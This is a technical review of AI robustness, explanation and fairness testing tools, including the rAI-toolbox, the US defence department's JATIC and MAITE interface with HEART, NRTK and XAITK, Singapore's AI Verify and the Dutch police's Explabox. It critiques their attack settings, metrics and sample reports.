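The example shows that the toolbox is well designed, but it doesn't show that a library has to support only one framework to be well designed. SecML separates an attack's goal from its solver while supporting more than one kind of model, and a framework-neutral library could also separate out transformations. Soklaski and colleagues don't measure how much work their design saves or compare its speed with ART's.

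Their argument is stronger for attacks on explanations. These attacks have to differentiate the explanation itself, so they can't run through ART's wrapper. The rAI-toolbox keeps the whole calculation in PyTorch, and its solver accepts any differentiable function in place of the network. To test explanation stability with the same solver, a tester could supply a function that returns an attribution map along with the class scores, then search for a small input change that alters the map but not the label. ReLU networks would still need smoothing during the search.

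Whether a tool needs to support several frameworks depends on who is testing. Developers who build their own PyTorch models lose little by using a PyTorch tool, and Captum is also built for PyTorch. An outside auditor can't choose the framework, and a bank may have an old TensorFlow model alongside decision trees. CERTIFAI can test all of these and compare them with one score. Another option is to keep the tools separate and agree on how they exchange data, as the US defence department does with its interface MAITE.

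Soklaski and colleagues also tried to make results easier to reproduce, which matters because an attack's settings can greatly change how strong it appears. Their companion library, hydra-zen, saves the full configuration of every run. In one example, a single command tests two networks at five perturbation limits and records the settings of all ten runs.

The rAI-toolbox's developers check its code with property-based tests, which feed a function many generated inputs and check a rule that should always hold. For example, projecting a perturbation back into the permitted range twice should give the same result as doing it once. This test could catch a bug in the projection step, but it would miss some bugs, since a function that always returned zero would also pass. It also can't show that an attack is strong.

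### Releases since 2021

piwheels' *rai-toolbox* (2021) page lists the first release, version 0.0.1, on 17 December 2021. Four more followed in May and June 2022, ending with 0.2.1 on 16 June. Lincoln Laboratory then published three trial versions of 0.3.1 between May and October 2023, but PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed 0.2.1 as the current stable version in November 2024.

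PyTorch 2.0 came out in March 2023, after that stable release. The toolbox uses basic parts of PyTorch that change slowly, so much of it may still work with newer versions, but a tester should check before relying on it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Responsible AI Toolbox / rAI-toolbox* page was still online in 2026. The slow pace of releases is little evidence for or against choosing a single framework, since research software often stops changing when a project loses its funding or staff.

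### Questions that neither search can answer

A counterfactual shows one way to change a prediction but doesn't show how much each feature contributed to it. In the loan example, man 1's savings supplied 10 of his 90 points, but his explanation mentions only income. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would attribute 80 points to income and 10 to savings. A concept picture has the same limitation, since it shows what can raise a class's score but not how much any part of a particular photograph contributed.

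Neither search identifies the neurons or layers that produced a prediction. The rAI-toolbox uses the network's internals to compute gradients, but its search still produces an altered input. To find out whether a group of neurons responds to horns, a tester would have to record the neurons' activations, or remove the neurons and measure the effect.

Finally, neither tool can trace a prediction to the training examples behind it. The diving cage is a reason to suspect a bias in ImageNet's shark photographs, but someone has to look through those photographs to confirm it.

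## The US defence department's shared interface for separate tools

A tool built around one search, like CERTIFAI or the rAI-toolbox, can't be used to answer every question about a model, so testers still need other tools. The US defence department has accepted this and worked on connecting separate tools. Its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme pays several companies and laboratories to develop separate Python testing libraries. MIT Lincoln Laboratory writes the shared interface, MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), which should let a tester run all of the libraries on the same model.

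JATIC began under the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) limits the programme to testing AI models, not the larger systems that contain them. The programme starts with image classification and object detection (finding and labelling each object in a picture). CDAO also names a lack of expertise among the department's testers as one of the main problems, so the tools have to work for people who may not notice when a result looks wrong.

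### Separate research programmes, separate tools

The department had separate tools to connect partly because it had funded their development separately. DARPA, its agency for long-range research, ran one programme on explanation and another on adversarial defence. The software company Kitware developed the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) out of the explanation programme, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. The defence programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, funded Armory, a testbed for attacks and defences, and part of IBM's work on ART. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which imitates the faults of real cameras, came from research for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that compared human and machine vision.

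Each programme had good reason to fund a tool that met its own needs, but little reason to fund one that also met another programme's. JATIC then funded XAITK and NRTK together. When Kitware won a one-year, $2.2 million second-phase award, it said it was exploring ways to combine them, such as using saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that matter most) to explain failures found with NRTK. Some of the gap between robustness and interpretability tools may therefore be due to budgets rather than technical difficulty.

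### Five components, and nothing for an explanation

Suppose a tester has models from four sources and three testing tools. If every tool expects its own format, connecting everything can take twelve pieces of translation code, one for each pair. With a shared format, each model and each tool needs one adapter, which makes seven. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* gives this translation work as the problem that MAITE should solve, and defines five types of component:

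| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Returns any single item: an input, its correct answer and notes about it | A photograph, "oil tanker", and the photograph's ID |
| Data loader | Delivers the items in batches | 16 photographs at a time |
| Augmentation | Takes a batch and returns a changed batch | The same photographs with blur |
| Model | Takes a batch of inputs and returns predictions | A score for each class |
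| Metric | Compares predictions with correct answers | Accuracy |

A robustness test fits this scheme well. The data loader delivers a batch of images, an augmentation blurs them, the model makes predictions and the metric computes the accuracy. To test haze instead of blur, the tester swaps the augmentation and keeps everything else.

Interpretability fits MAITE less well because none of the five components is an explanation. A heat map is neither a prediction nor a correct answer, so each explanation tool returns its maps in whatever form its developers chose. Insertion and deletion scores aren't MAITE metrics either, because a metric compares two finished batches, while these scores require rerunning the model each time some pixels change. A developer can still write a function that computes them for a MAITE model, but MAITE doesn't standardise the function's output.

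### What a type checker can verify

Python normally lets a program pass any object to any function, and a mismatch only appears when the program fails. MAITE uses two optional features to catch mismatches earlier. A protocol lists the functions and attributes an object must have, and the types of data those functions take and return. A static type checker reads the code without running it and reports where the types don't match.

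Here is a minimal model that meets MAITE's protocol for image classification:

```python
class OverheadClassifier:
    def __init__(self, network):
        self.network = network
        self.metadata: ModelMetadata = {"id": "overhead-1"}

    def __call__(self, images: Sequence[ArrayLike]) -> Sequence[ArrayLike]:
        return [self.network(image) for image in images]

model: Model = OverheadClassifier(network)
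```

`ArrayLike` covers arrays of numbers from several libraries, including PyTorch and JAX. The last line declares that the new object is a MAITE model, and that is where the checker does its work:

1. It looks for `metadata` with an ID.
2. It looks for `__call__`, the function that Python runs when a program uses the object like a function.
3. It checks that `__call__` accepts every kind of input that MAITE allows.
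4. It checks that `__call__` returns only kinds of output that MAITE allows.

If the developer had named the function `predict`, the checker would report an error on the last line before any test ran. The class only needs the right functions and attributes and doesn't have to inherit anything from MAITE, so developers can adapt an existing model with a few lines of code instead of rebuilding it.

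The checker can verify data types but not what the values mean. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE Layered Architecture* says that expectations such as the order of an image's dimensions, or that probabilities add up to 1, belong in written documentation because a type checker can't enforce them. Another example is the range of pixel values, which may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

A mistake about the pixel range is especially dangerous in a robustness test. Suppose the tester sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, assuming a scale from 0 to 1, but the images use 0 to 255. The attack can then change each pixel by only 0.1 out of 255, which is negligible, so the model will look very robust. The type checker does not detect the error, because both kinds of image are arrays.

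Even the ID can pass the checker without being useful. If the tester doesn't supply one, the JATIC attack library HEART generates a random one each time the tester wraps a model. Two runs on the same network then have different IDs, which makes their results harder to match later.

### Attacking an overhead-image classifier with HEART

HEART is a selection of ART's attacks with an added layer that follows MAITE. HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* uses ResNet-18, a small image network, trained to sort overhead photographs into six classes, such as "building", "oil tanker" and "vehicle lot". The test goes like this:

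1. Load the trained network and ten test images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Put the network in HEART's wrapper, stating the loss function, the number of classes and the pixel range, here 0 to 1.
3. Run PGD for up to 100 steps with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1.
4. Compare the accuracy on the original images with the accuracy on the attacked ones.

Accuracy fell from 80% to zero. This shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence of how fragile the network is, because the limit is about three times the usual 8/255 and the test used only ten images. A network that withstood a quarter of such attacks would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

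HEART also reports an average change of 33.07, far above the limit of 0.1, apparently because the two numbers use different distances. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, while 33.07 looks like the Euclidean length of the whole change. An image has 150,528 values, so changing every one by 0.1 gives a length of about 38.8. PGD therefore used most of the change the limit allowed. A much smaller change might also have worked, but the example doesn't test one.

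A second attack in the tutorial tries to make the model classify every image as "oil tanker", but the one result shown is classified as "building". The step size, also 0.1, may be the reason. It lets each pixel take only its original value or a value at either edge of the permitted range (unless it reaches black or white first), so the search is very coarse. A tester who copies these settings could conclude that a model is robust when the attack was just weak.

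The third attack draws a round patch, at most 45 pixels wide, in a corner of the image. It made the model classify images from other classes as "building" but had no effect on images of buildings, which already belonged to that class. An average over all six classes would hide this difference, and a tester who chose only images of buildings would conclude that the patch was harmless.

### Natural disturbances with NRTK

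NRTK simulates image disturbances that aren't attacks, such as the loss of detail from a particular sensor. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* offers these disturbances as MAITE augmentations. An augmentation can also record in an item's notes how it changed the item, such as the exact angle of a random rotation. The tester can then sort errors by disturbance strength without keeping a separate record.

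HEART packages its attacks in a similar form, and they return images, labels and notes. But its PGD attack has to be built for a particular model, whereas NRTK can blur a photograph without any information about the model.

That matters because MAITE is meant to make components interchangeable. A tester might build a PGD attack around network A, then replace A with B in the evaluation and forget to rebuild the attack. The types would still match and the test would run, but it would now be a transfer attack from A to B, which is usually weaker than a direct one. B could easily look safer than A only because nobody had attacked it directly. The same swap would be fair with NRTK.

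### Saliency maps with XAITK

XAITK would estimate which parts of a photograph led the same classifier to label it "oil tanker". OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* works with an object detector and follows the approach of RISE, a random-masking method by Petsiuk and colleagues. That approach needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it fits MAITE's model protocol.

The method takes a lot of computation because each mask requires another prediction. OpenTeams, the company behind the tutorial, says that a reasonable map may take 1,000 or more masks. Its example map with 200 masks is noticeably noisier than the one with 1,000. Small objects need more masks, because a random mask is less likely to cover the object and leave its surroundings visible.

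The colour of the covered areas matters too. Black may blend into a dark background, and white may resemble the object that the model is meant to identify. OpenTeams recommends the average colour of the dataset, which for its example is a neutral grey with red, green and blue values of 111, 112 and 111. In the code that runs the test, the last value is 11 instead of 111, which gives olive green. The program raises no error because it still receives three whole numbers. The example uses only one mask to save time, and its map is meaningless anyway, but someone who increased the number of masks and changed nothing else would get a plausible map made with the wrong colour.

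### Where the gradients come from

MAITE's model protocol provides only predictions, but PGD needs gradients. HEART can still run PGD because its wrapper extends ART's PyTorch wrapper and keeps the original network inside it (HEART, 2024, source code). The wrapped model therefore has both MAITE's functions and ART's.

A MAITE tool calls the model with a batch of images. The wrapper converts the images to ART's format, calls ART's `predict` and returns the predictions as a list. PGD, a white-box attack, instead gets the gradient from functions that the wrapper inherits from ART, which in turn use PyTorch. This works because HEART has the PyTorch network, and it doesn't involve MAITE.

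MAITE compatibility is therefore not enough for a white-box test. If a contractor put a model on a server and supplied a small MAITE object that sends images and receives class scores, XAITK and NRTK could test the model. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent* (PGD) could not, because it requires a fully differentiable model. The auditor would have to ask for the network itself, and the contractor may have used a server to avoid sharing it.

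HEART also includes attacks that need no gradients. HopSkipJump uses only the model's final labels, and another attack estimates the gradient from predictions. In the documentation, both run on the same PyTorch wrapper, but either could in principle use MAITE's predictions alone. Both need many predictions, and HopSkipJump's default settings allow up to 10,000 for a single estimate of which way to change the input.

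The extension also covers only ART's PyTorch wrapper, although ART itself can attack models from several frameworks. A tester who wants to run PGD on a TensorFlow classifier would have to use ART directly, even if the classifier meets MAITE's protocol.

PyTorch offers a partial way around the protocol. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) allows a model to return PyTorch tensors, and a tensor can carry a record of how PyTorch computed it. If a model leaves that record intact, another PyTorch tool can trace it back to the input and compute a gradient. But tool developers can't rely on the record, because MAITE doesn't require it and converting the tensor to an ordinary NumPy array removes it.

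An optional second protocol for models that can supply input gradients would be more dependable. It could resemble ART's existing `loss_gradient` and `class_gradient` functions. PGD and integrated gradients could both use it, and testers could use a type checker to find out in advance which models support these methods.

XAITK is less affected because the methods its developers connected to MAITE use only outputs. According to CDAO's slides, the toolkit also has white-box techniques. OpenTeams notes that the black-box saliency package is only one part of XAITK, which may explain the difference. Methods such as Grad-CAM still can't run through a MAITE model because it doesn't expose any layers.

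### What XAITK's developers found

Kitware already had users when it adopted MAITE. XAITK's *JATIC* records what went wrong and is the best available evidence on how much work a shared interface saves.

The developers began with object detection and considered either rewriting XAITK's interface to match MAITE's or writing a wrapper to translate between the two. They chose the wrapper, which mostly rearranges data, because rewriting the interface would have forced changes to a library that XAITK already used and broken existing applications. MAITE's object-detection protocol was largely modelled on that library, so rewriting should otherwise have been easy. They add that a younger library, or one with looser types, might do better to adopt the protocol directly.

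The developers noted that a MAITE classification model may return either probabilities or logits, which are the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. XAITK needs probabilities, so its wrapper has to detect which it has received and convert any logits.

If an image has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a mask lowers all three logits by 2, to 0, −1 and −2, the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A saliency method that treats the first logit as a probability would measure a drop from 2 to 0 and mark the masked area as very important, while a method that converts the logits to probabilities first would measure no change.

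Converting twice is also a mistake. If a tool applies softmax to the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it gets 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The first class still has the highest probability, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the error, but the model's confidence appears much lower.

The problem would come up in the overhead-image example, where ResNet-18 ends in a plain linear layer, so HEART's wrapper returns logits. Anyone who passes the same object to XAITK depends on the conversion working. MAITE's documentation isn't fully clear on this either, since one page allows both probabilities and logits while another describes a classification as a probability distribution.

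The largest difficulty with the classification wrapper was converting between types of array. Kitware's developers gave a Hugging Face classifier a NumPy array and got a PyTorch tensor back, because MAITE had converted the input but not the output. Another model might return something else, so every tool has to handle several types. The developers wanted a single shared conversion in both directions, because separate versions in each tool would be harder to maintain and might be inconsistent. They were less sure that the conversion should be automatic, since the next step might need a tensor anyway.

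Under MAITE's current guidance, each function should convert its inputs to the type it needs. This takes one line of code and usually works, though a tensor on a graphics card needs an extra step first. Each tool still has to do its own conversion, which Kitware's developers had hoped to avoid.

Kitware solved these ordinary engineering problems, but they show that "compatible" can mean anything from a model that works immediately to one that needs a wrapper and a guess about its outputs. AI-Compass avoids such problems because one group controls both ends of the connection. MAITE gives users a wider choice of tools, but also more places where the data can go wrong without an error message.

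### What the tools add to each other

NRTK and XAITK have gone furthest towards a combined test. NRTK's *Saliency Analysis with XAITK-Saliency* combines them because NRTK alone shows how far performance drops but not why. The combined workflow applies a disturbance at several strengths, makes a saliency map at each one and measures how the map changes. NRTK's developers have written versions for classification and object detection, and the classification version uses MAITE to connect a model and dataset from Hugging Face.

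Suppose a classifier recognises oil tankers by the pipes on deck. As the blur increases, the pipes disappear and the saliency map shifts to the water around the ship, but the prediction stays the same. The tester would learn that the network had switched to a clue that may fail in a harbour full of other ships. Neither NRTK nor a single saliency map would reveal this on its own.

The map can also change when the model still relies on the same parts of the image. Because the masks are random, two maps of the same undisturbed image differ slightly. A tester should therefore make a second map of the original image with new masks, and count only changes larger than the difference between those two maps. If blur halves the model's confidence, the scores may also shrink across the whole map, so it helps to compare the pixels' rankings as well as their scores.

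The test takes a lot of computation. Applying 1,000 masks to each of six versions of an image, the original and five strengths of blur, requires 6,000 predictions, or 600,000 for a hundred images. The test also covers only the disturbances that the tester chose. An attacker who wants to change the map while keeping the label, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, would look for the worst possible change to the image, and searching for it efficiently requires gradients.

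Testers could also use HEART and XAITK together. OpenTeams suggests using XAITK only on a few important images, such as those where an adversarial attack succeeded. HEART's patch attack would suit this well. A tester could check whether XAITK highlights the patch on images where the patch made the model label an oil tanker as a building. SecML's licence plate example needed the same experiment, though here the parts come from separate tools.

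OpenTeams has also built an application on top of the tools, described in *Checkmaite*. It was originally meant to bring all of JATIC's tools together, and it runs tests through a common programming interface or a graphical one. It looks to users much like a unified tool, but its guides to model evaluation cover only NRTK and XAITK, not HEART. A tester who wants to explain successful attacks may therefore still have to connect HEART separately.

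If a test needs only a model's outputs, a shared interface can give the tester everything a unified tool would. Tests that need gradients or layers still depend on access to the original network, which MAITE doesn't standardise.

### JATIC in 2026

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. The defence department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports. (The administration also calls the defence department the Department of War, though only Congress can formally change its name.) The department promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption. The report mentions the Maven Smart System (the department's main AI platform for command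 and intelligence) and the War Data Platform, but not JATIC.

The office has since become harder to follow from outside. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website lists only two officials and that the department's spokespeople wouldn't describe the current organisation. An earlier CDAO page, *Analytic Tools*, lists JATIC as covering robustness, resiliency, explainability and competence. The page uses the name Department of War, which dates from 2025, so JATIC was still an official programme after the renaming. It is unclear whether JATIC has kept its budget under the new office.

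Much of the software could outlast the programme, because HEART, NRTK, XAITK and the rAI-toolbox are open source. OpenTeams maintains Checkmaite with help from its users and says the project has grown beyond its original purpose. Open-source tools still need maintainers, and so do MAITE and the wrappers that connect each tool to it. If MAITE changes and a tool's wrapper isn't updated to match, that tool will stop working with the others.

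Image tools also meet a smaller share of the department's needs than they did in 2024. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes MAGNET, a separate toolkit for generative AI that is under development. MAITE's design allows for new kinds of input, such as text, but somebody has to define types for them and persuade tool developers to support those types.

The public evidence that JATIC's tools work together consists mostly of tutorials by their own developers, which show the connections between tools working on a handful of images or a small public dataset. No independent group appears to have published an evaluation of a real system using several of the tools, though the department may have done such work without releasing it. A useful first study would plant faults in a model and have two teams test it, one with the JATIC tools and the other with a unified tool such as AI-Compass,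 then compare how many faults each team finds and how long it takes.

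## AI Verify and Explabox, combined testing without access to model internals

JATIC's developers found it easiest to connect tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. AI Verify, from Singapore, and Explabox, from the Dutch police, consist entirely of such tests, and both cover fairness, explanation and robustness.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its data protection commission launched AI Verify in May 2022 and published its code in June 2023, according to the timeline in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. AI Verify consists of a software toolkit for testing models and a checklist covering how an organisation built and manages them.

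### From an uploaded model to a report

The toolkit's users begin with the report they want. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes how they lay it out page by page, and their choice of charts determines which tests they have to run. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* sets out the remaining steps:

1. Upload the model as a saved file.
2. Upload the test data, the correct answers and a background dataset that represents the population.
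3. Run the tests in a web portal or from the command line.
4. Fill in the checklists, and use a decision tree to choose suitable fairness metrics.
5. Pick a report template and attach the test results and checklists to it. The toolkit then generates the report.

Developers can run the tests while compliance staff fill in the checklists. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists the algorithms for each property.

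| Property | Algorithms | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Tests for classification and regression; Veritas, a set of tests for financial firms | Error rates of different groups |
| Explanation | SHAP; partial dependence; accumulated local effects | Predictions with different feature values |
| Robustness | Boundary attack; image corruptions | Accuracy before and after a change to the inputs |

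A partial dependence plot for age sets everyone's age to 20, averages the predictions, then does the same for 21 and so on. This can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Accumulated local effects avoid most of these by changing each person's age only within a narrow band and adding up the effects across the bands.

The image corruptions resemble NRTK's disturbances. The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* lists 19 corruptions, covering noise, blur, digital changes and weather, each at five strengths, so a full run gives 95 accuracy figures.

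Support for frameworks depends on how the tester connects the model, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* explains.

| Connection | Frameworks | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the model alone | scikit-learn, TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, XGBoost, LightGBM | Tables |
| Upload the model with its preprocessing code | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch | Tables and images |
| Query the model over an API | Any | Tables |

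The quick start guide is stricter about versions, listing scikit-learn 1.2.2, TensorFlow 2.12.0 and XGBoost 1.7.5, all from early 2023. A saved scikit-learn model may not load correctly in a different version, so a bank with a newer model may have to save it again or use the API.

The foundation calls all this black-box testing, although uploading a PyTorch model gives the toolkit the model's weights. The toolkit could use them to compute gradients, but it uses only the model's predictions, so it can also test decision trees, as CERTIFAI can.

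### What the sample credit report contains

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The company, "ABC Company", is fictional, and the answers in the checklist mostly rotate through "yes", "no" and "not applicable". The test figures come from running the toolkit on mock data, so they don't describe real lenders, but they show what information a reader of such a report would have.

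The explanation comes from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ features, the value is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others take values from the background dataset. The bracket is the change in that average when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction weights the sets so that every order of adding features counts equally. The calculation requires no access to the model beyond its predictions.

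The made-up lender in the CERTIFAI example calculates each applicant's total by doubling income and adding savings. The four applicants have an average income of 44.5 and average savings of 11. The first man has an income of 40 and savings of 10. His income contributes 2 × (40 − 44.5) = −9 and his savings contribute 10 − 11 = −1, which together explain why his total of 90 is 10 below the average.

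The sample report averages the absolute values over all applicants. Loan amount ranks first, followed by income, age, gender and race, then three other features. The report also states that these eight features contribute 100% to the predictions, which is necessarily true because the model has only eight features.

To assess fairness, the report compares error rates by gender. One metric is the false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given class that are wrong. The gap between the genders is 0.04 for one class and 0.01 for the other, which looks reassuring.

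The similar error rates for both genders are not reassuring, because the model is right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Tossing a coin would also give similar error rates, provided both genders defaulted about equally often. SHAP ranks gender fourth and race fifth in importance, so the model uses both, which the fairness figures alone would not have shown.

The fairness annex swaps the definitions of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. It also gives gaps of 0.013 for the false negative rate and 0.02 for the true positive rate in the same class. Those two rates add up to 1 within any group, so the plain difference between two groups must be the same size for both. The figures may be relative differences, but the annex doesn't describe them that way.

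The explanation test has a weaker standard than the other two tests. According to the annex, it checks whether explanations "can be generated for a given model". SHAP can generate one for any model that returns predictions, so almost every model would pass. The toolkit has no counterpart to the insertion and deletion scores, and it doesn't check whether an explanation is stable.

Small samples also make the results less precise. The sample report's robustness test used 2,500 rows, but the AI Verify Foundation's *FAQs* recommends 100 to save time. With 100 rows, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a gap of 0.04 between two groups would be impossible to tell from chance.

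### An optimised attack that doesn't report distance

AI Verify's main robustness test does include an optimised attack. The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* identifies it as the boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, who also worked on Foolbox, designed for models that return only a label. It works backwards from an error, much as CERTIFAI does:

1. Add heavy noise to the input until the model gets it wrong. AI Verify uses salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen values to an extreme.
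2. Take a small random step that stays about as far from the original input.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new version if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise go back and try another step.
5. Repeat, so that the input creeps along the decision boundary towards the original.

The attack needs many predictions. The version in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* runs for 5,000 iterations by default and tries up to 25 directions in each.

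This search naturally produces a distance, the size of the smallest change the attack found. AI Verify instead reports four numbers: the accuracy before the attack, the accuracy after it, the number of samples altered and the number the attack failed to alter.

This omission undermines the test because the boundary attack doesn't limit the size of the change. Suppose model A makes a mistake when an applicant's income changes by \$100, and model B only when it changes by \$50,000. A thorough search would find an error in both, so both would score zero accuracy. PGD avoids this because the tester fixes the maximum change, $\varepsilon$, in advance. With the boundary attack, the tester needs the distances, as in Foolbox's robustness score.

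In the sample report, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, and the toolkit warns that the model may not be robust. The report also gives a "successful perturbed rate" of 100%. This probably means only that the program produced an altered copy of each row, since accuracy would have been zero if the attack had caused an error on every row. If there are two classes and the attack tries to change the model's own prediction, it will also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which would raise the measured accuracy.

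The summary describes the drop in accuracy as large, but the technical annex states, a few lines below the two accuracy figures, that performance on both datasets is the same.

The one altered applicant in the report is the best evidence of what went wrong:

| | Age | Gender | Income | Race | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 1 | 64,570 | 2 | 1 |
| Altered | 0 | 233,600.6 | 154,520.6 | 37,768.3 | 0 |

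Nobody could submit this application. A likely cause is that the attack treats the table like an image. All the pixels in an image share one range, such as 0 to 255, so noise can set any of them to the same extremes, but in a table, an extreme that suits a loan amount makes no sense as a gender. The foundation warns that the method was designed for images and that tabular results need caution. RBC Borealis' *Adversarial robustness AdverTorch black box estimators*, a tutorial for a different attack library, avoids the problem by leaving categorical features unchanged.

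The SHAP ranking reveals a second fault in the robustness test. Gender is the fourth most important feature, so an ordinary difference of 1 in that column already affects the prediction. An attack should need far less than a change of more than 233,000, which suggests that the search stopped long before it had removed the excess noise. The explanation therefore helps to check a robustness test on the same model, but readers have to compare the two results themselves.

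This model is a logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, so its boundary is flat. Anyone with the uploaded file could rescale the features and calculate every applicant's exact distance to the boundary without an attack, as in the two-input linear example.

Version 2.2.1 of AI Verify's *aiverify-robustness-toolbox* plugin still uses the boundary attack on both tables and images, according to the plugin's page.

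### Joining tests to process checks

Only three of AI Verify's 11 principles have technical tests. The other eight are transparency, reproducibility, safety, security, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and social and environmental well-being. For these, the report relies on process checks, which record whether the organisation has documents showing it followed a certain procedure. The sample report has 85 checks, of which 32 are answered "yes", 29 "no" and 24 "not applicable".

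In one check, the company states whether it has taken steps against known adversarial attacks during training. An honest "yes" is evidence about the company and only indirectly about the model, which could still fail the first attack someone tries.

Some checks cover protections that a technical test on a saved model file can't measure. One is whether the company monitors the frequency and pattern of requests to its live system. A boundary attack takes thousands of queries, so this monitoring might catch an attacker whom the model itself would not resist.

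The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. One fairness check refers to sensitive features that testers should use to compare groups but that the model should not learn from. The sample company answered "not applicable", although SHAP shows that its model uses gender and race. The SHAP chart is on page 7 and the check is on page 50, and nothing in the report connects them. A rule that compares the list of sensitive features with the model's inputs would find this conflict without new software.

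The sample report keeps its results separate, whereas AI-Compass and Certifai combine theirs into one score. Separate results are better here because an average of 32 documents, chance-level accuracy and a gender gap of 0.04 would be meaningless.

### The Dutch government's assessment

The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) considered AI Verify for its algorithm management tool, AMT, and published its reasoning in *AMT-0005 Add support to run technical tests via AI Verify*, which supports using the technical tests without the rest of the package. AMT would run the tests in a self-contained software image, collect the results as structured data and store them wherever the ministry wanted.

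The ministry's developers saw four benefits: ready-made tests such as SHAP and fairness metrics, a standard way to add their own tests, code that loads and validates models, and any tests AI Verify adds later. Their examples don't include the boundary attack.

Their main reservation is that whoever writes a plugin decides what it outputs, so users can't control which measurements they receive. For example, the robustness test doesn't report the distance, so a tester who wants it has to change the plugin.

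They also worried about depending on AI Verify to support model formats. Supporting a model written in R, for example, would require changes to AI Verify's core. They expected AI Verify to add ONNX, but the list of supported models in the AI Verify Foundation's *Understanding the AI Verify Test Engine* doesn't include it.

### Explabox's four steps

The Dutch National Police and its AI laboratory at Utrecht University developed Explabox for text models that they analyse repeatedly and have to explain to different people. *The Explabox* (2024) criticises earlier packages, including IBM's AI Explainability 360 and AI Fairness 360, for problems such as covering only tests or only explanations and not working with recent Python versions.

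A tester gives Explabox a dataset and a model, then works through four steps:

| Step | What the tester gets |
|---|---|
| Explore | Facts about the data, such as text lengths and the number of examples with each label |
| Examine | Accuracy and similar metrics, with lists of the texts that the model got wrong |
| Explain | Reasons for single predictions, and summaries of the model's general behaviour |
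| Expose | The effect of changes to the text, and differences between groups |

Explabox can test any Python callable, meaning anything a program can call like a function, such as a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a few lines of code that query a remote service. It also imports scikit-learn and ONNX models directly. ONNX's lack of gradients doesn't matter because Explabox's tests need only predictions.

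The explanation method LIME makes many copies of a text with random words removed and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these predictions, giving more influence to copies closer to the original, and each word's weight shows how much it mattered. KernelSHAP works similarly but sets each copy's influence so that the word weights approximate Shapley values. Anchors looks for a small set of words that, when kept, leaves the prediction unchanged in nearly all altered copies. Its explanations resemble the rule-based ones of Ignatiev and colleagues, but it tests them on samples instead of proving them.

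The expose step also alters texts and reruns the model on them. A tester can put every text in capitals, add typos or swap "he" for "she", and compare the results with those for the original texts. *The Explabox* classes typos as a robustness test, characters that might crash the model as a security test, and performance by gender or country of origin as a fairness test.

Explabox is built from two packages that also work on their own, one for explanations and one for sensitivity tests. PyPI's *Text Sensitivity* describes the second as an extension of the first that uses the same general architecture. Explanation and robustness testing share code here because both need to alter a text and collect the new predictions. For the tester, though, the benefit is mainly convenience. The Explabox paper does not measure how many faults the toolkit finds, either alone or compared with separate tools.

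### Passing the typo test and failing an attack

Typo tests and gradient attacks can give opposite results for the same model. For example, a hypothetical classifier gives each word in a report to the police a weight and marks the report as urgent if the weights add up to more than zero. A woman reports a break-in at her apartment in 20 words, each with a weight of 0.15, so the total is 3.

A misspelled word is not in the model's vocabulary, so it adds zero to the total. Typos in half the words lower the total to 1.5, and the model still classifies the report as urgent. With 19 words misspelled, the total is 0.15 and the classification is still the same, so the model passes any typo test that leaves at least one word spelled correctly.

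But the model has learned a weight of −4 for "flat", because most training reports with that word were about flat bicycle tyres. If the woman writes "flat" instead of "apartment", the meaning stays the same, but the total falls by 4.15 to −1.15 and the model no longer classifies the report as urgent.

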